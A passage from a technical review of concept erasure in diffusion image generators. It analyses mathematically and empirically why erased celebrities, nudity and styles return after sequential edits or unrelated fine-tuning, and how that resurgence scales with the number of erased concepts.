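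Lee and colleagues erased only twelve concepts in a row, and a method that works for twelve can still fail over a hundred. In this test, CUIG-GradProj trained for 2,000 iterations per celebrity, or 200,000 in total. Wu and colleagues also ran both methods as competitors to their own, and both might have done better with different settings.

### Interference that grows with the square of the number

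Wu and colleagues explain the damage by adding up what all the edits do to a prompt that none of them targets. A single closed-form edit for one name has the form $\Delta_i = \alpha_i \beta_i^T$. For a prompt embedding $c$, the number $\beta_i \cdot c$ measures how strongly the prompt activates the edit, and $\alpha_i$ is the direction in which the output then moves. After $N$ edits, the squared length of the total change is

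$$\Bigl\lVert \sum_{i=1}^N \Delta_i c \Bigr\rVert^2 = \sum_{i} (\beta_i \cdot c)^2 \lVert \alpha_i \rVert^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (\beta_i \cdot c)(\beta_j \cdot c)(\alpha_i \cdot \alpha_j).$$

The left-hand sum has $N$ terms, one for each edit on its own. The right-hand sum has $N(N-1)$ terms, one for each ordered pair of edits. With 100 edits, that makes 100 individual terms and 9,900 for pairs. (For a prompt that names an erased celebrity, the researchers subtract the effect of that celebrity's own edit, because that part is intended.)

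Suppose each edit moves the output of an unrelated prompt by 1% of its original length. If all the movements are perpendicular, the pair terms vanish and 100 edits move the output by 10%, since $\sqrt{100} \times 1\% = 10\%$. If they all point the same way, the output moves by 100%, and the squared change is 100 times as large as in the perpendicular case. Movements in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the squared change could grow with $N^2$ but won't necessarily do so.

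Celebrity edits have a reason to line up, because they all redirect names to the same mapping concept. In SPEED's formula, $\alpha_i$ is the output for "person" minus the output for the celebrity, so every edit contains the same "person" part. To study the effect on the activations, Wu and colleagues split $c$ into a part along the embedding of "person", $c_*$, and a remainder $c_\perp$ perpendicular to it:

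$$\beta_i \cdot c = s\,(\beta_i \cdot c_*) + \beta_i \cdot c_\perp.$$

Here $s$ measures how much the prompt has in common with "person". If each edit also slightly changes the output for "person", any prompt with a large $s$ accumulates the changes from all hundred edits.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED. The first requires $\Delta_i c_* = 0$, so no edit may change the output for "person". This removes the terms that contain $\beta_i \cdot c_*$. The second reduces overlap between the $\alpha_i$. CEASE finds the main output directions of the total change from all earlier edits and removes the part of the new edit that lies along them. This second constraint applies only when the earlier edits already affect the new target substantially.

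| Constraints added to SPEED (v1.4) | Erased | Retained | FID on everyday captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 54.4% | 107 |
| Avoid earlier directions | 1.5% | 63.7% | 60 |
| Keep "person" fixed | 3.5% | 65.2% | 49 |
| Both | 3.5% | 65.9% | 46 |

As in the test by Li et al., this FID measures the distance from the unedited model's images. It isn't comparable with the scores of about 14 from Seo et al. and Lu et al., where the unedited model also has an FID score. Keeping "person" fixed accounts for most of the improvement, and the other constraint adds little once "person" is fixed.

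Even if both constraints worked perfectly, the $N$ individual terms would remain, so the squared interference could still grow in proportion to the number of edits. The constraints would also become impossible to satisfy for very long lists, because the smallest cross-attention layers in v1.4 have 320 outputs and so allow at most 320 mutually perpendicular directions.

The measured interference supports the explanation for SPEED. SPEED's interference rises steadily over the 100 edits, both for everyday captions and for "person", while CEASE's stays lower. The measurements don't support the explanation for UCE, whose interference on everyday captions ends slightly below CEASE's although its images are far worse. But they cover only the value matrices, and UCE also edits the keys, which may cause much of its damage.

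All of this concerns edits made one after another. In joint erasure, the solver processes all the names at once and can balance them against each other, so the $N^2$ argument doesn't directly predict the results of the MIT experiments.

### Return, noise or a stranger

Sun and colleagues' order tests, in which nudity returned after 13 later erasures, had similar results for objects and Van Gogh's style. When a target object was erased first, the finished HyperErase model still produced it in 69% of images, compared with 4% when it was erased last or when the network learned all the concepts together. A classifier identified Van Gogh's style in 74% of images from the unedited model, 22% when the style was erased last, and 84% when it was erased first. Image quality stayed normal throughout.

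With ESD, sequential erasure again ruined the images, so none of the erased objects appeared. The difference probably comes from where the two methods store their edits. HyperErase never changes the image model, so when the hypernetwork loses the ability to erase a concept, the model generates that concept again. Sequential ESD keeps changing the image model, and each step can damage the parts needed to generate anything.

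The celebrity sequences mostly end in damage too. Wu and colleagues show images generated for Hillary Clinton, one of the erased celebrities, after all 100 edits on v1.4. UCE, RECE and CUIG-GradProj produce black images or noise, while ESD still produces a recognisable likeness of her. Sculpting Memory tends to produce realistic pictures of something unrelated, neither the celebrity nor a generic person. CEASE produces a coherent portrait of someone else, as intended.

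We can't tell from these results whether ESD erased the celebrities and they later returned, or whether it never erased them. Wu and colleagues report accuracy at the end of the sequence, averaged over all 100 names. Telling these cases apart would also require each celebrity's accuracy immediately after their own erasure, $a_i^{(i)}$, and at the end, $a_i^{(N)}$. The difference $a_i^{(N)} - a_i^{(i)}$ would measure how much the later erasures had restored. If it were larger for names near the start of the sequence, later edits would be the likely cause.

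Their test of different orders doesn't answer this question. They shuffled the 100 celebrities five times for CEASE, and the overall scores barely changed. But every order has some names at the start, so the average could stay the same even if the earliest names always fared worst.

### Reading a resurgence score near zero

In the MIT study, UCE's score for 100 erased celebrities was still only 0.3% after full fine-tuning. In Li et al.'s test, which also had 100 erasures, UCE reduced the model's accuracy on retained celebrities by more than three quarters. If the MIT model was similarly damaged and fine-tuning didn't repair it, the score would probably have been near zero whether or not the erasure itself was durable.

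General damage to the model is a harder way to explain the MIT results for ten names. With ten names erased, UCE kept 71% accuracy on retained celebrities in Li et al.'s test, about four fifths of the original level. Damage on that scale might hide some returning celebrities, but it couldn't hide nearly all of them. UCE's flat curve may therefore be real for short lists but less certain for 100 names.

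There is also reason to trust the result for 100 names, because Suriyakumar and colleagues count an erasure as failed if it badly damages the retain set, and they still describe UCE as robust on this list. Their settings may well have preserved the model better than Li et al.'s did, since other groups' UCE results differ widely.

A test on everyday captions can miss the loss of concepts the model was meant to keep. After 100 sequential erasures on v1.4, Sculpting Memory scored almost as well as CEASE on everyday captions, with an FID of 47.5 against 46.2, but its accuracy on retained celebrities was 0.3%, compared with 65.9% for CEASE.

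Accuracy on the 90 retained celebrities outside the fine-tuning set would be more informative. If the fine-tuned model generates them about as well as the unedited model does, and the erased 100 still score 0.3%, UCE's erasure has lasted. If the 90 score about 20%, the erased celebrities' low score could reflect either lasting erasure or general damage to the model.

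## What mathematical models say about the number of erased concepts

The MIT team has proposed two simplified models of why resurgence happens, and neither includes the number of erased concepts, $N$. The first, from the February 2025 version of the study, has one erased interval on a line. The second, added in the third version, is a linear denoiser with an erased subspace. Both can be extended to more erased concepts with a little algebra. In the linear model, erasing more concepts increases the total pull of fine-tuning on the weights but not the pull on each concept, so the model doesn't explain why resurgence grew with $N$ for ESD. Resurgence does grow with $N$ in a different linear model, in which the erased names have something in common.

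### A gap in a bell curve

Suriyakumar and colleagues use a one-dimensional model that replaces images with single numbers. The original data follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1. The "concept" is the interval from −2 to −1, which holds 34% of the data. To erase it exactly, they train a small diffusion model only on numbers outside the interval. To imitate imperfect erasure, they leave a fraction $\rho$ (up to 30%) of the interval's probability in place. They then fine-tune the diffusion model on a normal distribution with mean −1, again without the interval, and add a penalty to keep it from forgetting its earlier training.

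Even the model trained on no numbers from the interval gave it a little probability. The researchers suspect this is because diffusion models tend to learn smooth distributions, which can't drop sharply to zero at the edge of a gap. Fine-tuning then increased the probability inside the interval. In 10,000 samples from each model, the number inside the interval rose after fine-tuning by about the same amount for every value of $\rho$.

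If an algorithm erases each concept less completely when it has more concepts to erase, this model therefore predicts a higher score after fine-tuning but the same increase from fine-tuning.

The two data sets are mirror images of each other around −1.5, the middle of the gap. Before fine-tuning, 76% of the training data lie to the left of the gap, and afterwards 76% lie to the right. A model trained from scratch on the second set should therefore leave as much probability in the gap as one trained on the first. The increase must come from fine-tuning the model from one set to the other, or from the penalty that limits how far it moves. A diffusion model learns the score, the gradient of the log-probability, which may explain the increase. For a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation 1, the score at $x$ is $m - x$. The average of the scores for means −2 and −1 is the score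 for a mean of −1.5, so a model that stops halfway between those scores could put its peak in the middle of the erased interval.

If this is the mechanism, the effect depends heavily on the geometry of the data. The old data are densest at one edge of the gap and the new data at the other, and pictures of Adam Driver may not lie between two groups of pictures of other celebrities in the same way.

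### One gap or a hundred

We can bring $N$ into the one-dimensional model by assuming that training blurs the data with a random error of standard deviation $h$. If the data have density $f$ beside a gap, about $0.4hf$ of probability leaks across each edge, so a wide gap receives about $0.8hf$ from its two edges.

A hundred separate gaps receive a hundred times as much in total as one gap does, so the amount per concept doesn't change. But if the hundred intervals are next to each other, they form one long gap with only two edges. The total is still $0.8hf$, and the average per concept falls to a hundredth of that. Erasing a concept's neighbours helps keep it erased, because no nearby data is left to leak in.

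Erasing concepts can also raise the density $f$, because the probability removed is redistributed over the rest of the data. If each concept held 0.5% of the original data, erasing 100 would remove half of it and double the density everywhere else. Each separate gap would then receive twice as much leakage as it would if very few concepts were erased. So the one-dimensional model can give constant, falling or rising leakage per concept, depending on where the concepts lie and how common they are. This result covers only the leftover probability, because the fine-tuning step is harder to extend to many gaps.

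### A linear denoiser

In February 2025, Suriyakumar and colleagues listed the lack of a theoretical characterisation of resurgence as a limitation of their work. The third version partly addresses this with a linear model that replaces the neural network with a single matrix, $W$.

Let $x_0$ be a clean fine-tuning image, written as a vector, and assume that these images have mean zero and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The noisy image at step $t$ is

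$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n,$$

where $n$ is random noise with variance 1 in every direction. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the image is left. The denoiser's estimate of the noise is $Wx_t$. The erased concepts occupy a subspace $C$ with $k$ dimensions, and the matrix $P_C$ projects onto it. The fine-tuning images occupy a subspace $S$. Erasure is complete if $P_C W = 0$, which means that the denoiser's output has no component in $C$.

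The team's analysis includes a measure of the overlap between $C$ and $S$, but neither of its two bounds contains $N$. When erasure is complete, the gradient has an exact formula. The fine-tuning loss is $L = \mathbb{E}\lVert Wx_t - n\rVert^2$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L = 2W\bigl(\alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I\bigr) - 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,I.$$

Multiplying by $P_C$ gives the part of the gradient inside $C$. The term with $W$ vanishes because $P_C W = 0$, which leaves

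$$P_C\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C, \qquad \lVert P_C\nabla L\rVert_F = 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{k}.$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and for a projection onto $k$ dimensions it equals $\sqrt{k}$. Because the term containing the covariance $\Sigma$ has dropped out, the first step of fine-tuning affects the erased directions equally strongly whether the new images show celebrities or furniture.

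When $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the gradient inside $C$ has norm 1.41 with one erased direction and 14.1 with 100. Its component along each erased direction has magnitude 1.41 in both cases, so with 100 directions the weights as a whole move ten times as far, but no single concept returns faster.

Later steps don't change this. Let $w$ be the weight that the denoiser gives to one erased direction, and let $v$ be the variance of the fine-tuning images in that direction. If the direction is one of the principal axes of $\Sigma$, a training step of size $\eta$ adds

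$$2\eta\bigl[\sqrt{1-\alpha_t} - (\alpha_t v + 1 - \alpha_t)\,w\bigr]$$

to $w$. Neither $k$ nor the weights for the other erased directions appear in this expression.

If erasure is incomplete, the fine-tuning images matter from the start. Let $r = \lVert P_C W\rVert_F$ measure what is left of the denoiser's output in $C$, and let $M$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\alpha_t\Sigma + (1-\alpha_t)I$. The triangle inequality gives

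$$2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)k} - 2Mr \;\le\; \lVert P_C\nabla L\rVert_F \;\le\; 2\sqrt{(1-\alpha_t)k} + 2Mr.$$

Again, only $k$ appears, not $N$. The two are equal if each celebrity's face adds exactly one new direction. If faces share directions, $k$ grows more slowly than $N$, and if each face adds several of its own, $k$ is larger than $N$.

Gradient clipping, a common training technique, could even reverse the trend, making concepts from longer lists return more slowly. It scales the whole gradient down whenever its norm exceeds a set limit. With a limit of 1, and ignoring the gradient outside $C$, a single erased direction receives a gradient of size 1, while 100 directions receive only 0.1 each.

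The linear model explains why fine-tuning would disturb an erasure at all, but not why each concept would become more fragile when more concepts are erased. Resurgence did grow with the number of erased concepts for ESD, so the cause must be something the linear model leaves out.

### Moving the weights is not the same as restoring the face

A large gradient in $C$ also doesn't imply that the erased concept comes back. If the fine-tuning images have no variance in some direction, the noisy image contains only noise in that direction. The best denoiser removes all of that noise, so the finished picture has nothing in that direction.

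Suppose the original training images had variance 1 in some direction, and again take $\alpha_t = 0.5$. The best weight for those images is $\sqrt{0.5}/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.71$. Erasure sets the weight to zero, and fine-tuning on data with no variance in that direction moves it towards $1/\sqrt{0.5} = 1.41$.

| State of the denoiser | Weight $w$ | Estimate of the clean image in this direction |
|---|---|---|
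| Original | 0.71 | $0.71\,x_t$ |
| After erasure | 0 | $1.41\,x_t$ |
| After long fine-tuning | 1.41 | 0 |

The middle row shows an odd kind of erasure. The denoiser estimates that there is no noise in the erased direction, so it leaves all the noise in the picture. The result is static, whereas an algorithm such as UCE is supposed to produce a portrait of someone else.

The weight passes its original value, 0.71, as it rises from 0 to 1.41. At this noise level, the concept would return briefly and then fade as fine-tuning continued. The weights at other noise levels pass their original values at different times, so the generated image might never be entirely right. In the MIT experiments, by contrast, more fine-tuning steps brought back more of the celebrities erased with MACE.

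An erased concept returns lastingly only if the fine-tuning images vary in the erased direction. If their variance there is 0.2, the fully fine-tuned model generates pictures with variance 0.2 in that direction, compared with 1 originally. Celebrity portraits could well have such variance, since faces have a lot in common. That would also fit the finding that fine-tuning on objects brought back fewer celebrities, which the first-step formula can't explain.

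How much of this applies to Stable Diffusion is uncertain. A linear denoiser is less of a caricature than it seems, at least for very noisy pictures. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* compares the scores that trained networks learn with formulas for simple distributions. At moderate to high noise, the learned score is mostly the linear one for a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the data:

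$$s(x;\sigma) = (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}(\mu - x),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\Sigma$ is the data's covariance and $\sigma$ is the noise level. But the details that distinguish one celebrity from another appear later, at lower noise, where the linear approximation is less reliable.

The linear denoiser also has no prompt, so it can only erase a direction from every picture, whereas ESD-x changes what the model draws in response to a name. And because it has only one matrix, it can't represent a difference between the layers that erasure edits and the layers that fine-tuning changes. Aladawi and colleagues attribute the weakness of ESD-u to the overlap between these layers. ESD-u edits the same weights that ordinary fine-tuning updates, so the new gradients can reverse the edit directly.

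### The trouble with a smallest eigenvalue

The MIT team's bound measures the overlap between $C$ and the fine-tuning images with a smallest eigenvalue, so it is hard to use for comparing lists of different lengths.

The matrix $P_C$ has eigenvalue 1 for each of the $k$ directions in $C$ and 0 for every direction perpendicular to $C$. Its smallest eigenvalue over the whole space is therefore zero unless $C$ fills the space, which would mean that everything had been erased. Restricting the calculation to $S$ makes more sense, and the smallest eigenvalue is then the minimum of $\lVert P_C u\rVert^2$ over all unit vectors $u$ in $S$. But this minimum is also zero if $C$ has fewer dimensions than $S$, because some direction in $S$ is then perpendicular to all of $C$. With ten fine-tuning directions, the measured overlap is zero for one or five erased directions, even if all five lie inside $S$,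 and can be positive only when at least ten directions are erased.

A lower bound proportional to this number would be zero for the short lists and might be positive for the long ones. This does not imply that resurgence grows with list length, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with any amount of resurgence for the short lists.

Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, prove a more general theorem of the same type. They study "spillover", the change that fine-tuning on a few examples causes on other inputs. For squared-error training in which the weights stay close to their starting point, they show that, up to constants and smaller terms,

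$$\text{spillover} \;\ge\; \gamma^2 \times \text{average squared change on the fine-tuning examples}.$$

$\gamma^2$ measures how strongly the other inputs are affected when the weights move in the least influential direction that the fine-tuning examples can push them. The researchers point out that the bound gets weaker as the fine-tuning set grows, because a single direction with no effect on the other inputs is enough to make $\gamma$ zero.

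For a single cross-attention matrix, the "other inputs" could be the names of the erased celebrities. If each name is one embedding, fine-tuning on ten people changes the matrix in ten directions, and the bound is zero for any list of fewer than ten erased names. The theorem also concerns only the size of the change, so a picture that changes from one stranger to another counts as spillover just as much as one that changes back to Tom Cruise.

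The experiments in the same work are more useful here than the bound. In linear and simple non-linear models, spillover followed $\gamma$, but the distance between inputs did not predict it. Keeping the weights near their starting values did not prevent it. If image generators behave the same way, that would help explain why the MIT team found no effect when they sorted fine-tuning celebrities by their CLIP similarity to the erased ones.

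### Relearning part of what was lost

Long before concept erasure in image generators, a small literature studied how forgotten associations return in simple networks. *Unicycling Helps Your French* (Harvey and Stone, 1995) described the spontaneous recovery of associations when a network learns unrelated tasks. In a related effect, later named *free-lunch learning*, a network learns two sets of associations, partly forgets both, and then improves on both when it relearns only one. People showed the same effect with a scrambled keyboard, where relearning the positions of some letters helped them remember the rest.

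*Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) explains geometrically why relearning some associations usually helps recover the others. Every association depends on all the weights, and relearning some associations moves the weights closer to their old values.

These models do count the items. Let the network have $n$ weights, let $N$ be the number of associations that it doesn't relearn, and let $F$ be the number that it does. Suppose that forgetting adds random noise to the weights, equally in all directions. Relearning $F$ associations removes the part of the noise that lies in the $F$ directions of their inputs, which is on average a fraction $F/n$ of its squared length. If the inputs are random, the squared error on each of the other associations also falls by $F/n$ on average:

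$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{F}{n}.$$

The recovery rate for each item that is not relearned does not depend on how many such items there are, as long as the network has room for all of them ($N + F \le n$). With 768-dimensional embeddings and ten fine-tuning celebrities, the recovered share is 1.3%. Random noise and unrelated names therefore give a constant rate that is far too low to explain the ESD results.

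How the network forgets can reverse the result. Stone and Jupp (2008) prove in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that if forgetting shrinks all the weights towards zero instead of adding noise, relearning some associations makes the others worse on average. Put simply, their geometric explanation is that shrinking weakens every association evenly, and relearning one set restores that set's contribution to the weights, which only interferes with the other set. In their simulations, networks with 100 weights relearned 50 of 100 associations, and the harm increased with the amount of shrinkage.

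Neither theorem applies directly to erasure algorithms, which don't add random noise or shrink the weights evenly. But the contrast between the theorems is another reason not to judge an edit's durability by its length alone.

Another important difference is that in free-lunch learning, the network has also forgotten the items it relearns. This is true of an erased image model only if the erasure damaged the retained celebrities too.

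### An edit that all the names share

ESD does cause such damage. In Seo and colleagues' test with 50 names, ESD-x suppressed the retained celebrities almost as much as the erased ones, so the edit seems to have affected celebrities in general rather than just the 50 on the list. A recent model of forgetting in language models suggests how this could make resurgence grow with $N$.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then on new biographies whose answers resembled only those in B. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without further training on A, and then slowly declined. They reproduced this pattern in a small network where each fact's input vector combines a part shared by all facts with a part unique to that fact. Training on the new facts first shifted all the old facts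 in the same direction. This shift was reversible and hid the old facts without erasing them. Changes specific to each fact built up more slowly and caused the lasting loss.

The reason for the difference in speed is that every training example contributes to the common part, while only one in many contributes to the part specific to a given fact. The same arithmetic applies to a list of erased names. Let each name have an embedding of length 1,

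$$c_i = \sqrt{s}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-s}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the direction that all celebrity names share and $e_i$ is specific to one name. All these directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so the product of any two different names is $s$. Suppose that each step of ESD pushes the output for one name in the direction "less like a celebrity", by one unit. The output for every other celebrity then moves by $s$. After $T$ steps spread evenly over $N$ names, the outputs have moved by

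$$T\Bigl(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\Bigr)\ \text{for an erased name}, \qquad Ts\ \text{for any other celebrity}.$$

As the list of erased names grows, a smaller share of each name's movement is specific to that name. With $s = 0.5$ and 50 erased names, other celebrities move 98% as far as the erased ones, which resembles what Seo and colleagues found.

Now fine-tune on $F$ celebrities who weren't on the list, until the model draws them as well as before. Their outputs have to move back by $Ts$, which takes $T'$ steps, where $T'\bigl(s + \tfrac{1-s}{F}\bigr) = Ts$. Every erased name moves back by $T's$ at the same time. Dividing this by the distance that erasure had moved it gives

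$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{s^2}{\bigl(s + \frac{1-s}{F}\bigr)\bigl(s + \frac{1-s}{N}\bigr)}.$$

For ten fine-tuning celebrities, as in the MIT experiments, the formula gives these values:

| Overlap between names, $s$ | 1 erased | 5 erased | 10 erased | 100 erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 19% | 28% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 76% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.83 | 81% | 94% | 96% | 98% |

Each concept's resurgence now grows with the length of the list. The last row uses the $s$ that matches ESD's recovered share of 98% for 100 celebrities. This value implies that a celebrity erased alone would also mostly come back, and the MIT team described resurgence as very high when ESD erased a single celebrity. The fit to ESD's 98% is rough because a face classifier's accuracy doesn't rise in proportion to the output of one matrix.

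The number of steps $T$ cancels, so the formula predicts growth whether ESD trains for 1,000 steps in total or for 100 steps per name. The explanation based on less training for each name instead predicts a flat curve when every name gets 100 steps.

By the same reasoning, resurgence under UCE should not change with the number of erased concepts. The ten fine-tuning celebrities are all among the 100 in the retain set. If UCE preserves their outputs, the model already draws them correctly, so fine-tuning has little to repair and should do little to restore the erased names, however many there are. The argument would fail if UCE had badly damaged the retained names, as it did in some other groups' tests.

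SDD fits the model less well. It has no loss term for retained concepts, so it should behave like ESD, but the MIT team reported no growth in resurgence as more concepts were erased. On the celebrity lists, SDD's incomplete erasure could hide the effect. On the object lists, the predicted growth may be too small to see. With $s = 0.5$ and eight fine-tuning objects, the predicted recovered share rises only from 67% for three erased objects to 74% for five.

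There is some direct evidence that unrelated fine-tuning can reverse an edit. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examines small networks that compute logical formulas made of clauses. The researchers erased one clause, fine-tuned on others, and compared the direction of the resulting weight change with the direction of the original edit. In every scenario, nearly all of the change lay along the line of the edit, which would rarely happen if fine-tuning changed the weights at random. The researchers took this to mean that fine-tuning mostly reverses the erasure. The experiment doesn't vary the number of erased clauses.

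Researchers could easily test whether ESD's edits are mostly shared by averaging the embeddings of many celebrity names to estimate $\mu$, then measuring how much of the change to each cross-attention matrix acts on that direction for lists of 1, 5, 10 and 100 names. They could then remove that part of the edit before fine-tuning. Palit and colleagues did something similar in a pretrained language model, where removing one direction from each weight update restored the old facts. For ESD, this should immediately bring back the celebrities who weren't on the list. With a short list, the erased celebrities should stay partly suppressed, and fine-tuning should do little to restore them. With 100 names, nearly everyone should come back before any fine-tuning.
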